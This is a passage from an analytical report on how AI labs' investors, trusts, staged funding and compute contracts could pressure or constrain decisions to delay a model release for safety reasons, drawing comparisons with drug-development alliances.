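Anthropic presents the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust can then try to prevent them through the directors it elects. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, which would be a more direct power than those known.

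It is also unclear who at Anthropic has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. If the chief executive released a model that alarmed the trustees, they might have to persuade their four directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would, and customers could have been using the model for weeks by then.

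The trust's slowness matters less when Anthropic wants to delay and an investor wants it to hurry. In that case the trustees only have to leave the directors in place, and the investor can't remove them. The trust is therefore probably better at protecting cautious management from investors than at restraining reckless management.

### OpenAI's foundation and its investors

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, in October 2025. Directors of these companies must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

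Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, Stokel-Walker reports. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank can't elect any. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release.

The foundation formally controls a larger share of OpenAI's board than the trust does of Anthropic's. But the foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would also cut the value of the foundation's stake by 10%.

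Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by keeping Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, off the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

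Microsoft once had an observer too. It obtained the position after OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. An observer can't block a decision, but may learn of a planned delay while the directors are still debating it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the position gave Microsoft no formal authority but may have given it some real authority, since it could lobby the directors before they decided.

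OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for its 2025 reorganisation, because the change affected Microsoft's existing rights to profits and technology, and the two companies negotiated for months. A right to approve a reorganisation doesn't include a right to approve a model, but an investor can use it in a wider dispute by withholding approval until the lab gives way on another subject. OpenAI's need for agreement put Microsoft in a strong negotiating position in 2025. Microsoft would have less to withhold if OpenAI decided to postpone a model, because that would not normally require a change to the company's structure.

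### What regulators found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, which gave it much better access to the contracts than outside critics had. Its staff found, based on the companies' own documents, that the cloud companies held consultation, control and exclusivity rights.

Consultation and control rights apply directly to a lab's decisions, while an exclusivity right limits who else the lab can deal with. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal over new capacity instead. It gave up that right in OpenAI's reorganisation that October. A lab bound by exclusivity can still delay a model, but a dispute with the investor is riskier because the lab can't turn to another provider.

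The FTC redacted the public version of the report, so readers can't see exactly which decisions each right covered or rule out that one covered model releases. The staff's main published concerns were about competition: access to computing power and engineers, the cost of switching to another cloud, and the sensitive information that investors could obtain. A cloud company that could block a partner's model could protect its own models from competition, so the staff would have had good reason to mention such a power if they had found one. The lack of any published mention is weak evidence against a veto, given the redactions.

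When Anthropic listed, Lina Khan, who had opened the inquiry as FTC chair, told Axios that the investors' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners' conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked more directly how much power the investors had. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control if it effectively determines that policy, and a controlling interest if it owns a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a deal that moves an investor to a higher level if the businesses are large enough.

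In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA found no new merger to review, because Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 and had not acquired de facto control since. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing capacity was important to the assessment, and the CMA noted that this dependence had fallen after the companies changed their cloud agreement in January 2025. It also warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of all concerns.

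In November 2024, by contrast, the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Its decision two months earlier on Amazon's investment in Anthropic is much less informative. That deal fell outside the CMA's jurisdiction whether or not Amazon had influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was too small.

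The CMA's finding about Microsoft is the best official evidence that a strategic investor can influence a frontier lab without votes or a board seat. But the finding concerns commercial policy in general. The CMA did not find that Microsoft had pressed OpenAI to release a model, and the test for material influence depends only on what an investor is able to do.

The finding about Google is partly out of date. Lichtenberg reports that Google had invested about $33 billion in Anthropic by the time of the listing, up from roughly $3 billion in January 2025. Google has also become a much larger supplier. Its shares still carry no votes, but the CMA's treatment of Microsoft suggests that a regulator reviewing Google today would look closely at the computing contracts. The CMA may examine any shareholding of 15% or more for signs of material influence, and Google's limit of 14.99% is just below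 that. This may not be the reason for the limit, since 15% is also a threshold in Delaware's takeover law.

### Can an investor forbid or force a release?

No published clause at either lab lets a strategic investor forbid a release or force one the lab wants to delay. The evidence is considerably stronger for Anthropic, whose registration statement came with an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

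The redacted passages are unlikely to contain a veto. The rule Anthropic relied on allows a company to omit information only if it is not material, meaning it would not matter much to a reasonable investor. Anthropic earns nearly all its money from its models, so a clause that let Amazon block the release of one would matter to anyone considering buying its shares.

The argument has a gap because Rijo's list of the published exhibits does not appear to include the main cloud-service contracts. Anthropic would still have had to disclose any material veto in those contracts to investors. A lesser right, such as early access to a new model or advance notice of a delay, could more easily have gone undisclosed.

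A comparable argument cannot be made for OpenAI while its registration papers remain confidential. Investors cannot veto decisions through votes because of the foundation's power over the board, but a contract could still require Microsoft's or Amazon's consent to particular decisions. Because of its redactions, the FTC's report does not settle whether any contract does.

An investor could also go to court. Delaware lets stockholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares, sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests. Amazon and Google easily meet that threshold at Anthropic, whether or not they have votes. But the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that postponed a model's release after worrying test results should be able to meet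 that standard, and the delay might be over before a judge heard the case.

Strategic investors have other rights that don't depend on votes. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw promised money, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. An investor with such rights may be able to make it more expensive for Anthropic to delay releasing a model, though it can't order a release.

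## Money released in stages, and the decision to stop

An investor without votes can still hold back money that it has promised but not yet paid. Google and Amazon have each promised Anthropic more money if certain conditions are met, and Amazon has made a similar promise to OpenAI. If a lab missed a condition because it delayed a model, the money might arrive late or not at all.

Drug companies have funded their partners in stages for decades, so economists have been able to study which projects the partners stop and whether they stop the right ones.

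### Why a drug company pays in stages

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. The first usually has fewer than 30 participants and mainly tests safety. The second tests safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and the third may involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large drug companies of $15.2 million, $23.5 million and $86.3 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars. In the same research, 71% of drugs went on from the first phase to the second, and 44% of those went on to the third.

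A funder that promised to pay for all three trials regardless of the results would owe $125 million. If it can stop after each trial, it pays for the second 71% of the time and the third 31% of the time, so it expects to spend about $59 million. It saves the difference only if it actually stops when the results are bad.

Milestone payments also protect a funder when its partner knows more than it does. A small firm with private doubts about its drug would accept $40 million upfront but see little value in a promise of $100 million on approval. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, explain that funders often delay payments for this reason, and to keep the small firm working hard after it signs.

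Once the project is under way, the same payments can give the small firm a reason to continue even when the evidence is poor. Suppose the drug company pays the small firm $15 million when the second trial starts, and the small firm keeps the money even if the trial fails. This payment gives the small firm more reason to continue and the drug company more reason to stop, so whether the trial goes ahead depends on which of them has the right to decide.

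### A model of the decision to continue

Guedj and Scharfstein describe the decision with a short model. After the first trial, a firm estimates the chance *p* that a second trial will succeed. Success is worth *X*, the trial costs *I*, and the firm could sell the compound for *A* if it stopped. It should continue if

*p* × *X* − *I* ≥ *A*.

Managers may have their own reasons to continue. Much of what they know may be useless outside this project, they may lose their jobs if the firm closes, or they may simply be too optimistic. If continuing is worth an extra *b* to them, they go ahead if

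*p* × *X* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*.

Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $25 million, and the compound would sell for $5 million. The firm should continue if the chance of success is at least 15%. If *b* is $10 million, its managers will continue if the chance is at least 10%. At 12%, they run the trial, which leaves the owners $6 million worse off on average than selling the compound.

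A shortage of cash can stop small firms from continuing with bad drugs. A firm with no cash must raise the full $25 million, and no sensible investor will provide it for a project worth $24 million (12% of $200 million). But a firm with $10 million needs only another $15 million, which an investor can expect to get back. Small firms with plenty of cash should therefore be the most likely to continue.

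The model has no milestone payments, but they are easy to add. If a partner paid the firm $10 million for starting the second trial, the firm's threshold would fall from 15% to 10%, even if its managers cared only about profit.

### Small firms, large firms and cash

To test the model, Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. They classed a company as early-stage if its revenue was $30 million or less. Such companies usually had one or two drugs in development and none on the market. The table lists them as small firms, divided by how much cash they had.

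| | Large firms | Small firms with less than $30m in cash | Small firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in first-phase trials | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Went on to the second phase within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, went on to the third phase within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Small firms were more willing than large firms to continue after the first trial, and the drugs they continued with did worse. In second-phase trials, tumours shrank in 12% of large firms' patients and 6% of small firms' patients. Regulators eventually approved 28.6% of the large firms' drugs that reached the second phase within two years, compared with 8.5% of the small firms'.

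The gap in willingness to continue barely changed when Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for how novel each drug was and how large its market might be. This makes it less likely that the small firms were taking sensible gambles on drugs that would earn more if they worked. The small firms' successful drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year, against $99.7 million for the large firms' drugs. Only seven of the small firms' drugs reached the market, so this comparison is rough.

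The evidence that cash made small firms less selective is fairly good for the decision to move a drug to the second phase and weaker for the decision to move it to the third. The 3.2% in the table is only one drug out of 31, and the 25.0% is seven out of 28. Guedj and Scharfstein also used a method that doesn't depend on a fixed cut-off date. By that method, small firms with plenty of cash moved to the second phase at more than twice the rate of large firms, but small firms with and without plenty of cash were about equally slow to reach the third.

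Cash may also be partly a sign of investor enthusiasm. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that firms raise more of it when the stock market values them highly, and such firms may have overconfident managers.

About 62.5% of the small firms' drugs already belonged to an alliance with a large drug company at the time of the first trial. Guedj and Scharfstein found that these drugs reached the second phase about as often as the others, although a partner that can stop paying might be expected to prevent a small firm from continuing with a poor drug. They didn't compare the alliances' contracts, so they couldn't tell whether the partners lacked the power to stop these projects or chose not to use it.

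The study also provides little evidence about danger, since the problem with most of its bad drugs was probably that they didn't work. The first trial mainly tests safety, yet the share of patients who had toxic reactions did not reliably predict whether a drug's development continued. The sample may have been too small to reveal an effect, and cancer doctors tolerate side effects that would end the development of a headache pill.

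How the results on cash apply to AI labs depends heavily on what a lab's managers want. Having money left the managers of small drug firms free to do what they preferred, which was to continue. The managers of a rich AI lab can hold back a model that worries them without asking anyone for funding, but if they are too attached to their next model, they can also press on without having to convince an outsider that it's worth it.

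Outside investors don't always favour caution, either. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drugs from private firms, and suspected that many of these firms relied on venture capital. They thought venture investors might stop weak projects, since these investors also pay in stages. But a firm with a drug in later trials may find it easier to list on the stock market, so investors who want a quick listing might push a drug into a trial that isn't worth running. This was a conjecture, but it describes how an investor could speed up a project without a formal right to do so.

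### Projects under contract

Large drug companies can also be slow to stop a project if it belongs to an alliance. Guedj (2005), in *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, examined 4,057 drug candidates that 40 large companies sponsored between 1984 and 2001. In 447 cases, the company worked under contract with a smaller firm that had discovered the drug. Guedj could therefore compare how the same company treated its own projects and its partners'.

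The companies continued the contract projects more often than their own, after adjusting for differences between the projects and between the companies. Yet the contract projects were less likely to succeed.

Guedj suspects that the contracts were too rigid. A company that runs short of money or finds a better drug can drop its own project whenever it likes, but under a contract it may have promised to carry out certain work or may have to negotiate before changing course. Consistent with this, he found that spending on alliance projects responded less to the company's cash flow and its other projects than spending on in-house projects did.

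If he is right, a funder's threat to stop paying is weaker than it looks. The rigid contract wastes money on bad drugs, but it also protects the smaller partner from a funder that changes its mind. An AI lab with a long contract might be similarly protected if a safety delay annoyed its investor, depending on what the contract lets the investor withhold.

The small firms could also have been hiding doubts about their drugs. Suppose a firm sells the rights to a drug with promising early results without revealing its reasons to doubt it. The drug company sees the good results and continues, and the drug fails later. Guedj would observe the same pattern even if the contract were perfectly flexible. Adjusting for the type of drug doesn't help, because it doesn't account for what the seller knows and keeps to itself.

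### Do drugs with partners do worse?

Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after bad used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Gary Pisano looked for it in 1997 in a sample of 260 biotechnology projects. According to *A breath of fresh air* (2009), he found, as Guedj did later, that licensed drugs were less successful than those a company developed in-house.

Danzon and colleagues found the opposite in a larger and more recent sample of 1,910 compounds that more than 900 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. They counted each disease separately, so a drug that a firm tested against three cancers appeared three times. They looked at whether each drug-disease pair completed a given phase, and adjusted for the firm's experience and the type of disease, among other things.

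An alliance made almost no difference in the first phase of trials, when 88% of all cases succeeded anyway. Drugs in alliances were 9 percentage points more likely to succeed in the second phase than comparable drugs that a firm developed alone, and 14 points more likely in the third. Danzon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the partners' experience, which matters more in large, complicated trials.

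The data showed some signs of a lemons problem. Drugs that small firms licensed to medium-sized ones were about 9 percentage points less likely than average to complete the first phase. Drugs that small firms licensed to large companies did not have this disadvantage, perhaps because large companies are better at recognising a bad offer.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as success. Whether a drug completes the second phase depends partly on its results and partly on someone's decision to continue. If large companies are too willing to continue projects under contract, as Guedj found, their partnered drugs will often complete the early phases even if the drugs are poor. The third-phase result is harder to explain this way, because success there depends largely on the regulator's approval.

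Guedj and Scharfstein raise a related objection about experience. Large firms might succeed more often in the second phase because they had already dropped their worst drugs, not because they ran better trials.

Danzon and colleagues also could not rule out that large companies simply pick the best drugs. If a drug company licensed the 20 most promising of 100 compounds and then did nothing useful, those 20 would still do better than the other 80. Selection could also explain Pisano's result, because small firms may license out their weakest compounds and keep the best.

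*A breath of fresh air* addressed this problem by modelling how firms chose which compounds to advance. It covered more than 3,000 projects that firms took into preclinical or clinical trials in the United States between 1980 and 1994. After correction for firms' choices, licensed compounds did about as well as those from in-house research. The earlier studies may therefore have disagreed largely because their samples reflected different choices of drugs, although the correction depends on how accurately the model describes those choices.

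None of these comparisons isolates pressure from the funder. That would require comparing similar drugs developed under different contracts, and Danzon and colleagues had too little information on the contract terms to do so. The best evidence on terms remains Lerner and Tsai's finding that alliances did worse if the firm signed when money was scarce and gave most of the control to its funder. But that finding is about whether drugs succeeded, which is only loosely related to whether their developers were free to stop.

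### Google's and Amazon's conditions

Google's funding of Anthropic resembles a drug alliance more closely than most AI deals do. Zinner reports that under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to that additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months and on conditions in certain computing agreements with other companies. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to it.

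Anthropic had not drawn any of this money by 30 June 2026. It says that its revenue has always exceeded the targets.

Amazon also committed its money in stages. It bought about $5 billion of shares in April and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion installments. Anthropic can draw each installment after reaching a milestone for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon.

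Published totals for Google's promised investment in Anthropic differ. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets. Rijo, who examined the contracts, also puts the money tied to revenue targets at $30 billion. Zinner, drawing on the same filing, reports only $20 billion still to come.

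The figures would fit together if Google had paid a second $10 billion between the April announcement and the October filing. Its $40 billion would then have been $20 billion paid and $20 billion still available. Lichtenberg's estimate that Google had invested about $33 billion by the time of the listing supports this. Google had put in $2.55 billion by January 2025 and bought $10 billion of shares at the listing, so two payments of $10 billion in between would bring the total to $32.55 billion.

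Amazon's figures follow the same pattern. Nolan reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion before paying another $5 billion in the spring, and had promised up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes reports that by October it had invested $18 billion and had $15 billion left to provide. It therefore seems to have paid a further $5 billion in the meantime.

This account is reconstructed from totals, not from payment records. The financing agreements are in Exhibits 4.3 to 4.7 of the registration statement, but Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding are redacted, so outsiders can't calculate how close Anthropic is to missing either.

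Google's purchase of shares at the listing should have reduced its remaining financing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that any shares Google bought there would lower the available financing by the same amount, up to $10 billion. That would leave $10 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon that still depend on conditions. This $25 billion is roughly a ninth of what Anthropic had after the listing, which was well over $200 billion.

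### Could a safety delay cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target?

A delay could reduce a lab's sales, but the effect depends on how the lab delays. If Anthropic postpones training, it loses no sales until the new model would have gone on sale. Holding back a finished model slows its growth almost immediately. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is worse, because existing revenue may fall.

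Here is a case in which Anthropic holds back a finished model for three months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The remaining assumptions are invented:

- without a delay, revenue grows by 20% each quarter;
- with the delay, revenue doesn't grow in the first quarter of 2027, then resumes growing by 20% a quarter;
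- Google checks the twelve-month total at the end of September 2027;
- if Anthropic misses the target, Google defers $10 billion until Anthropic reaches it.

| Revenue ($bn, rounded) | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| January–March 2027 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| April–June 2027 | 29.4 | 24.5 |
| July–September 2027 | 35.3 | 29.4 |
| Twelve-month total | 109.5 | 94.7 |

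The delay reduces the year's revenue by nearly $15 billion, or about 14%. If the target is $85 billion, Anthropic still meets it comfortably. If the target is $100 billion, Anthropic misses it in September but passes it before the end of December, when its twelve-month total reaches $109.5 billion.

Google could therefore withhold $10 billion for about three months. Anthropic pays Broadcom 9% a year on the notes that cover its chip rent. Borrowing $10 billion elsewhere at that rate for three months would cost it $225 million, about 1.5% of the revenue it lost by holding back the model. Anyone at Anthropic arguing against the delay on financial grounds would talk about the lost sales and might not mention Google.

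A faster-growing lab loses more from a delay. If revenue would otherwise grow by 50% a quarter, the same three-month delay reduces annual revenue by about 29%. Anthropic has grown very fast recently, earning more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first two combined. But it agreed to Google's targets in March, before most of that growth, so they may now be far below its revenue.

The length of a delay also matters less than how close Anthropic is to the target. If Anthropic is $30 billion above or below it, a delay of a few weeks doesn't affect Google's payment. If it is $1 billion short in the last month before a check, releasing a model early could decide whether it gets the money on time. A small biotechnology firm faces the same temptation when it needs one more patient to trigger a payment.

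The contract lets Google defer the money but doesn't require it to. Google could still pay if Anthropic missed a target for safety reasons, or it could quietly make clear beforehand that it wouldn't. As a rival, Google may even be pleased to see Claude delayed. But the threat of deferral is weak against a company as rich as Anthropic, which could look for other investors. It did so in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion in a funding round whose leaders included GIC (2026), one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds.

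Google's other condition concerns Anthropic's computing agreements with third parties. A model's release date shouldn't affect this condition directly, but it might matter if Anthropic tried to postpone or cancel capacity during a long pause, depending on what those agreements require.

### Capacity milestones

Amazon's milestones concern computing capacity. Anthropic can use that capacity to serve customers with its existing models while it holds back a new one, so the milestones have little to do with whether it releases a model.

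Whether a pause in training could affect the staged payments depends on how the contract measures capacity. If Anthropic reaches a milestone when Amazon finishes building and delivers the chips, Amazon's construction schedule determines when the money becomes available, and a pause would not change that. If the milestone depends on how much capacity Anthropic orders or accepts, Anthropic might miss it by stopping expansion for safety reasons.

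The second arrangement would reward Anthropic for growing, regardless of what its tests found. To get another $5 billion, it would have to take on more computing capacity, which may bring larger bills, due even during a delay. The milestone might then discourage future delays more than the $5 billion itself does.

Losing one stage of the money would still be a modest setback. Because of Amazon's 12% limit, some or all of the money might remain an interest-free loan, Zinner reports. If Anthropic could borrow at 9%, a $5 billion loan of this kind would save it $450 million a year. If it missed the milestone, it would lose that saving but not $5 billion, since it would have had to repay the loan if it never converted into shares.

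### Conditions on OpenAI's money

Amazon made a larger share of its money for OpenAI conditional. It promised to invest $50 billion in February 2026, alongside OpenAI's plan to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Founded reported that $35 billion of the investment depends on milestones such as a stock-market listing or technical progress.

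A safety delay could postpone a listing. A company preparing to sell shares wants to show growth, and it would have to explain to investors why its best model wasn't on sale. This pressure resembles Guedj and Scharfstein's conjecture about venture investors who push a drug into a later trial to make a listing easier. But a serious accident shortly before the listing would probably do more harm than a delay, so a cautious lab could argue that holding back the model protects the $35 billion.

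If the technical milestone depends on what a model can do, OpenAI could reach it with a model that it never releases. OpenAI could then hold back the finished model and still receive the money, but it might lose the money if it postponed training that model. The condition would therefore discourage caution during development and have little effect on the decision to release.

Someone also has to judge whether the lab has made enough progress. Partners in a drug alliance can usually agree on whether the first patient has received a dose, but a lab and its investor would find it much harder to agree on whether a model has reached some general level of ability. OpenAI and Microsoft had a condition of this kind in their agreement until they removed it in April 2026. Foley reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

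In April 2025, SoftBank announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but might reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its corporate reorganisation by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October.

Delaying a model would not have affected SoftBank's condition. But OpenAI needed to satisfy California's attorney general before it could reorganise, and their agreement covered safety as well as ownership. If those talks had continued into December, OpenAI would have had reason to settle quickly, with $20 billion at stake. The deadline might have made it accept stricter safety terms than it wanted, since the attorney general was under no such pressure.

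The effect of any of these conditions depends on how badly the lab needs the money. Suppose a lab has $20 billion and spends $5 billion a month more than it earns, so it can last four months. If a three-month safety delay postpones a listing that would release $35 billion, the lab may run out of money before the investor pays. Its managers would probably look for a way to shorten the delay, even if the investor had never asked them to.

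## Computing capacity that must be paid for whether or not it is used

Drug alliances offer no close parallel to the bills an AI lab faces during a delay. Most of the money in an alliance flows from the drug company to the research firm, and none of the 25 control rights that Lerner and Merges counted commits the firm to buying anything from its funder. A biotechnology firm that pauses a trial still has to cover its rent and salaries. During a delay, Anthropic would also have to keep paying its shareholders Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing capacity it might not be using.

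### How a minimum turns time into a cost

A lab with a minimum-spend commitment may save nothing by leaving capacity idle during a delay. Sean reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon enforce the minimum through a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. Anthropic therefore pays nothing extra if its usual spending exceeds the minimum.

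Google's minimum is about $16.5 billion a year if Anthropic spreads it evenly over the contract. If Anthropic had planned to spend $20 billion with Google in a given year, and a safety delay led it to stop using any of Google's capacity for six weeks, its spending would fall to about $17.7 billion. That is still above $16.5 billion, so Anthropic would save $2.3 billion and owe no true-up. If it had planned to spend only $16.5 billion, it would save nothing.

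It also matters how often the two companies compare spending with the minimum. If they check only at the end of the contract, heavy use late in the contract can make up for light use earlier. A quarterly check leaves much less time to catch up. Zinner mentions "adjustments and exceptions" to the shortfall payments, but without the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much these reduce the payments.

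Suppliers have an ordinary commercial reason to demand these promises. They have to build data centres and buy chips long before the customer pays, and the chips lose value if the customer leaves. The customer gets a lower price in return.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which draws on the amended registration statement of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

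Anthropic's payment obligations are largest between October 2027 and December 2030. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, they total about $381 billion over that period, or $117 billion a year. After 2030 the average drops to about $30 billion a year, although Anthropic will presumably sign new contracts by then.

The total combines firm promises, contracts that Anthropic can leave, and capacity that may never arrive. The table lists the largest amounts Anthropic has disclosed, by supplier. The three cloud minimums come from the 2 November amendment. The figures for SpaceXAI and TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) come from the original October filing.

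| Supplier | Amount | Period | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Firm minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Firm minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Firm minimum |
| Broadcom | About $125bn | Five years | Rent on leased equipment |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel after an initial period |
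| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125bn to $150bn | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Estimate |

The three firm minimums add up to $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the total. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of contractual commitments because the cost depends on how much capacity is delivered and at what price. Adding up every row would therefore overstate what Anthropic must pay whatever happens.

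*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that another $213.8 billion or so of the commitments may not have to be paid, because it either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or falls under termination rights that a party can already use. For example, $34.9 billion promised to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

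But these soft commitments would hardly help Anthropic with a delay this winter. They made up only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026, and the other 94% was firm.

Anthropic does not have to pay for capacity that its suppliers haven't delivered. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was late. A safety delay that coincided with a late data centre might cost very little.

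Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reports. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time. This puts pressure on safety decisions, because a lab that has to grow quickly to pay its bills is less able to choose slower growth, even for a quarter.

Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic leaves itself some slack. According to EconoTimes, he told a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn, and that it plans for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are sound, Anthropic could pay its bills in about nine cases out of ten, and a short delay in an average year would use up only part of the margin. A delay in a bad year would be harder to afford. Amodei spoke before Anthropic signed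 the Google and Amazon contracts in the table.

Anthropic's firmest purchase contracts are with companies that own part of it. SpaceXAI, which was not among the suppliers that bought shares at the listing, agreed to terms that are much easier to leave, but Anthropic pays for that flexibility. At full delivery, the SpaceXAI capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than the average monthly bill from any other supplier Anthropic names, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The firmer terms could reflect investors using their position to tie the lab down, or they could reflect lower prices, and there are too few contracts to separate the two effects.

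Ownership could even make a supplier more lenient. If Google waived a $1 billion true-up payment from Anthropic, Google's 13.4% stake would in principle gain $134 million, an offset that a supplier without shares would not get. The offset is too small to make Google generous, but it works in the lab's favour.

### Chip rent paid with debt

Broadcom, which makes the chips that Anthropic leases, has agreed to accept debt in place of some of the rent. Rijo reports that under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary can cover its quarterly payments by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom. Anthropic must then pay that rent later, with interest.

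The notes normally carry 9% interest a year. Anthropic pays 13% on any notes it issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the amount owed, so the debt compounds. A note for $1 billion of rent grows as follows:

| | At 9% | At 13% |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | $1.09bn | $1.14bn |
| After three years | $1.31bn | $1.47bn |

If sales were disappointing during a safety delay, Anthropic could pay Broadcom with the notes and keep its cash for Google and Amazon, whose contracts don't appear to offer the same choice. The full $42 billion would cover about a third of the rent. This would give Anthropic time, but also a larger debt to repay with revenue from later models.

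The 13% rate would matter only if the delay led to a breach. Postponing a model is presumably not a breach in itself, but failing to pay might be. If Anthropic spread the rent evenly over five years, it would owe about $6.25 billion a quarter. Issuing notes for one quarter's rent at 13% instead of 9% would cost about $250 million more in the first year. Anthropic can afford that today, but a company already in breach would be much less able to.

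*Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. A lender's interest in a safety decision differs from a shareholder's. Broadcom collects only its rent and interest even if a risky release doubles Anthropic's value, but it could lose most of what it is owed if the release causes a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic. A lender should therefore dislike reckless releases, but it will also dislike any delay long enough to threaten the payments.

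Some of the chip financing now involves banks as well. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom will support the chips' resale value up to the amount of the senior debt, the loans that the new company repays first.

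If Anthropic needed relief from these rents during a long pause, it might have to persuade the lenders as well as Broadcom. Banks that have lent against the rent have less to gain from being patient than a supplier, which can weigh one missed payment against years of future business.

### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI has not published a comparable table. In spring 2026, The Decoder, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together had about $2 trillion of future cloud revenue under contract, roughly half of it from OpenAI and Anthropic.

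That allows a crude estimate of OpenAI's share. Anthropic's firm minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are now $276 billion. The Decoder gave a higher figure for Google alone, $200 billion over five years, which would bring Anthropic's total to about $355 billion. Subtracting these two totals from $1 trillion leaves between $645 billion and $724 billion for OpenAI. This estimate is for the spring and excludes chips and data centres that OpenAI obtains from other companies.

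Much of this money goes to OpenAI's shareholders. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, though the companies have since amended the agreement. If OpenAI spread its $100 billion Amazon contract evenly over eight years and Amazon could demand full payment, OpenAI would owe Amazon about $1.4 billion during a six-week delay.

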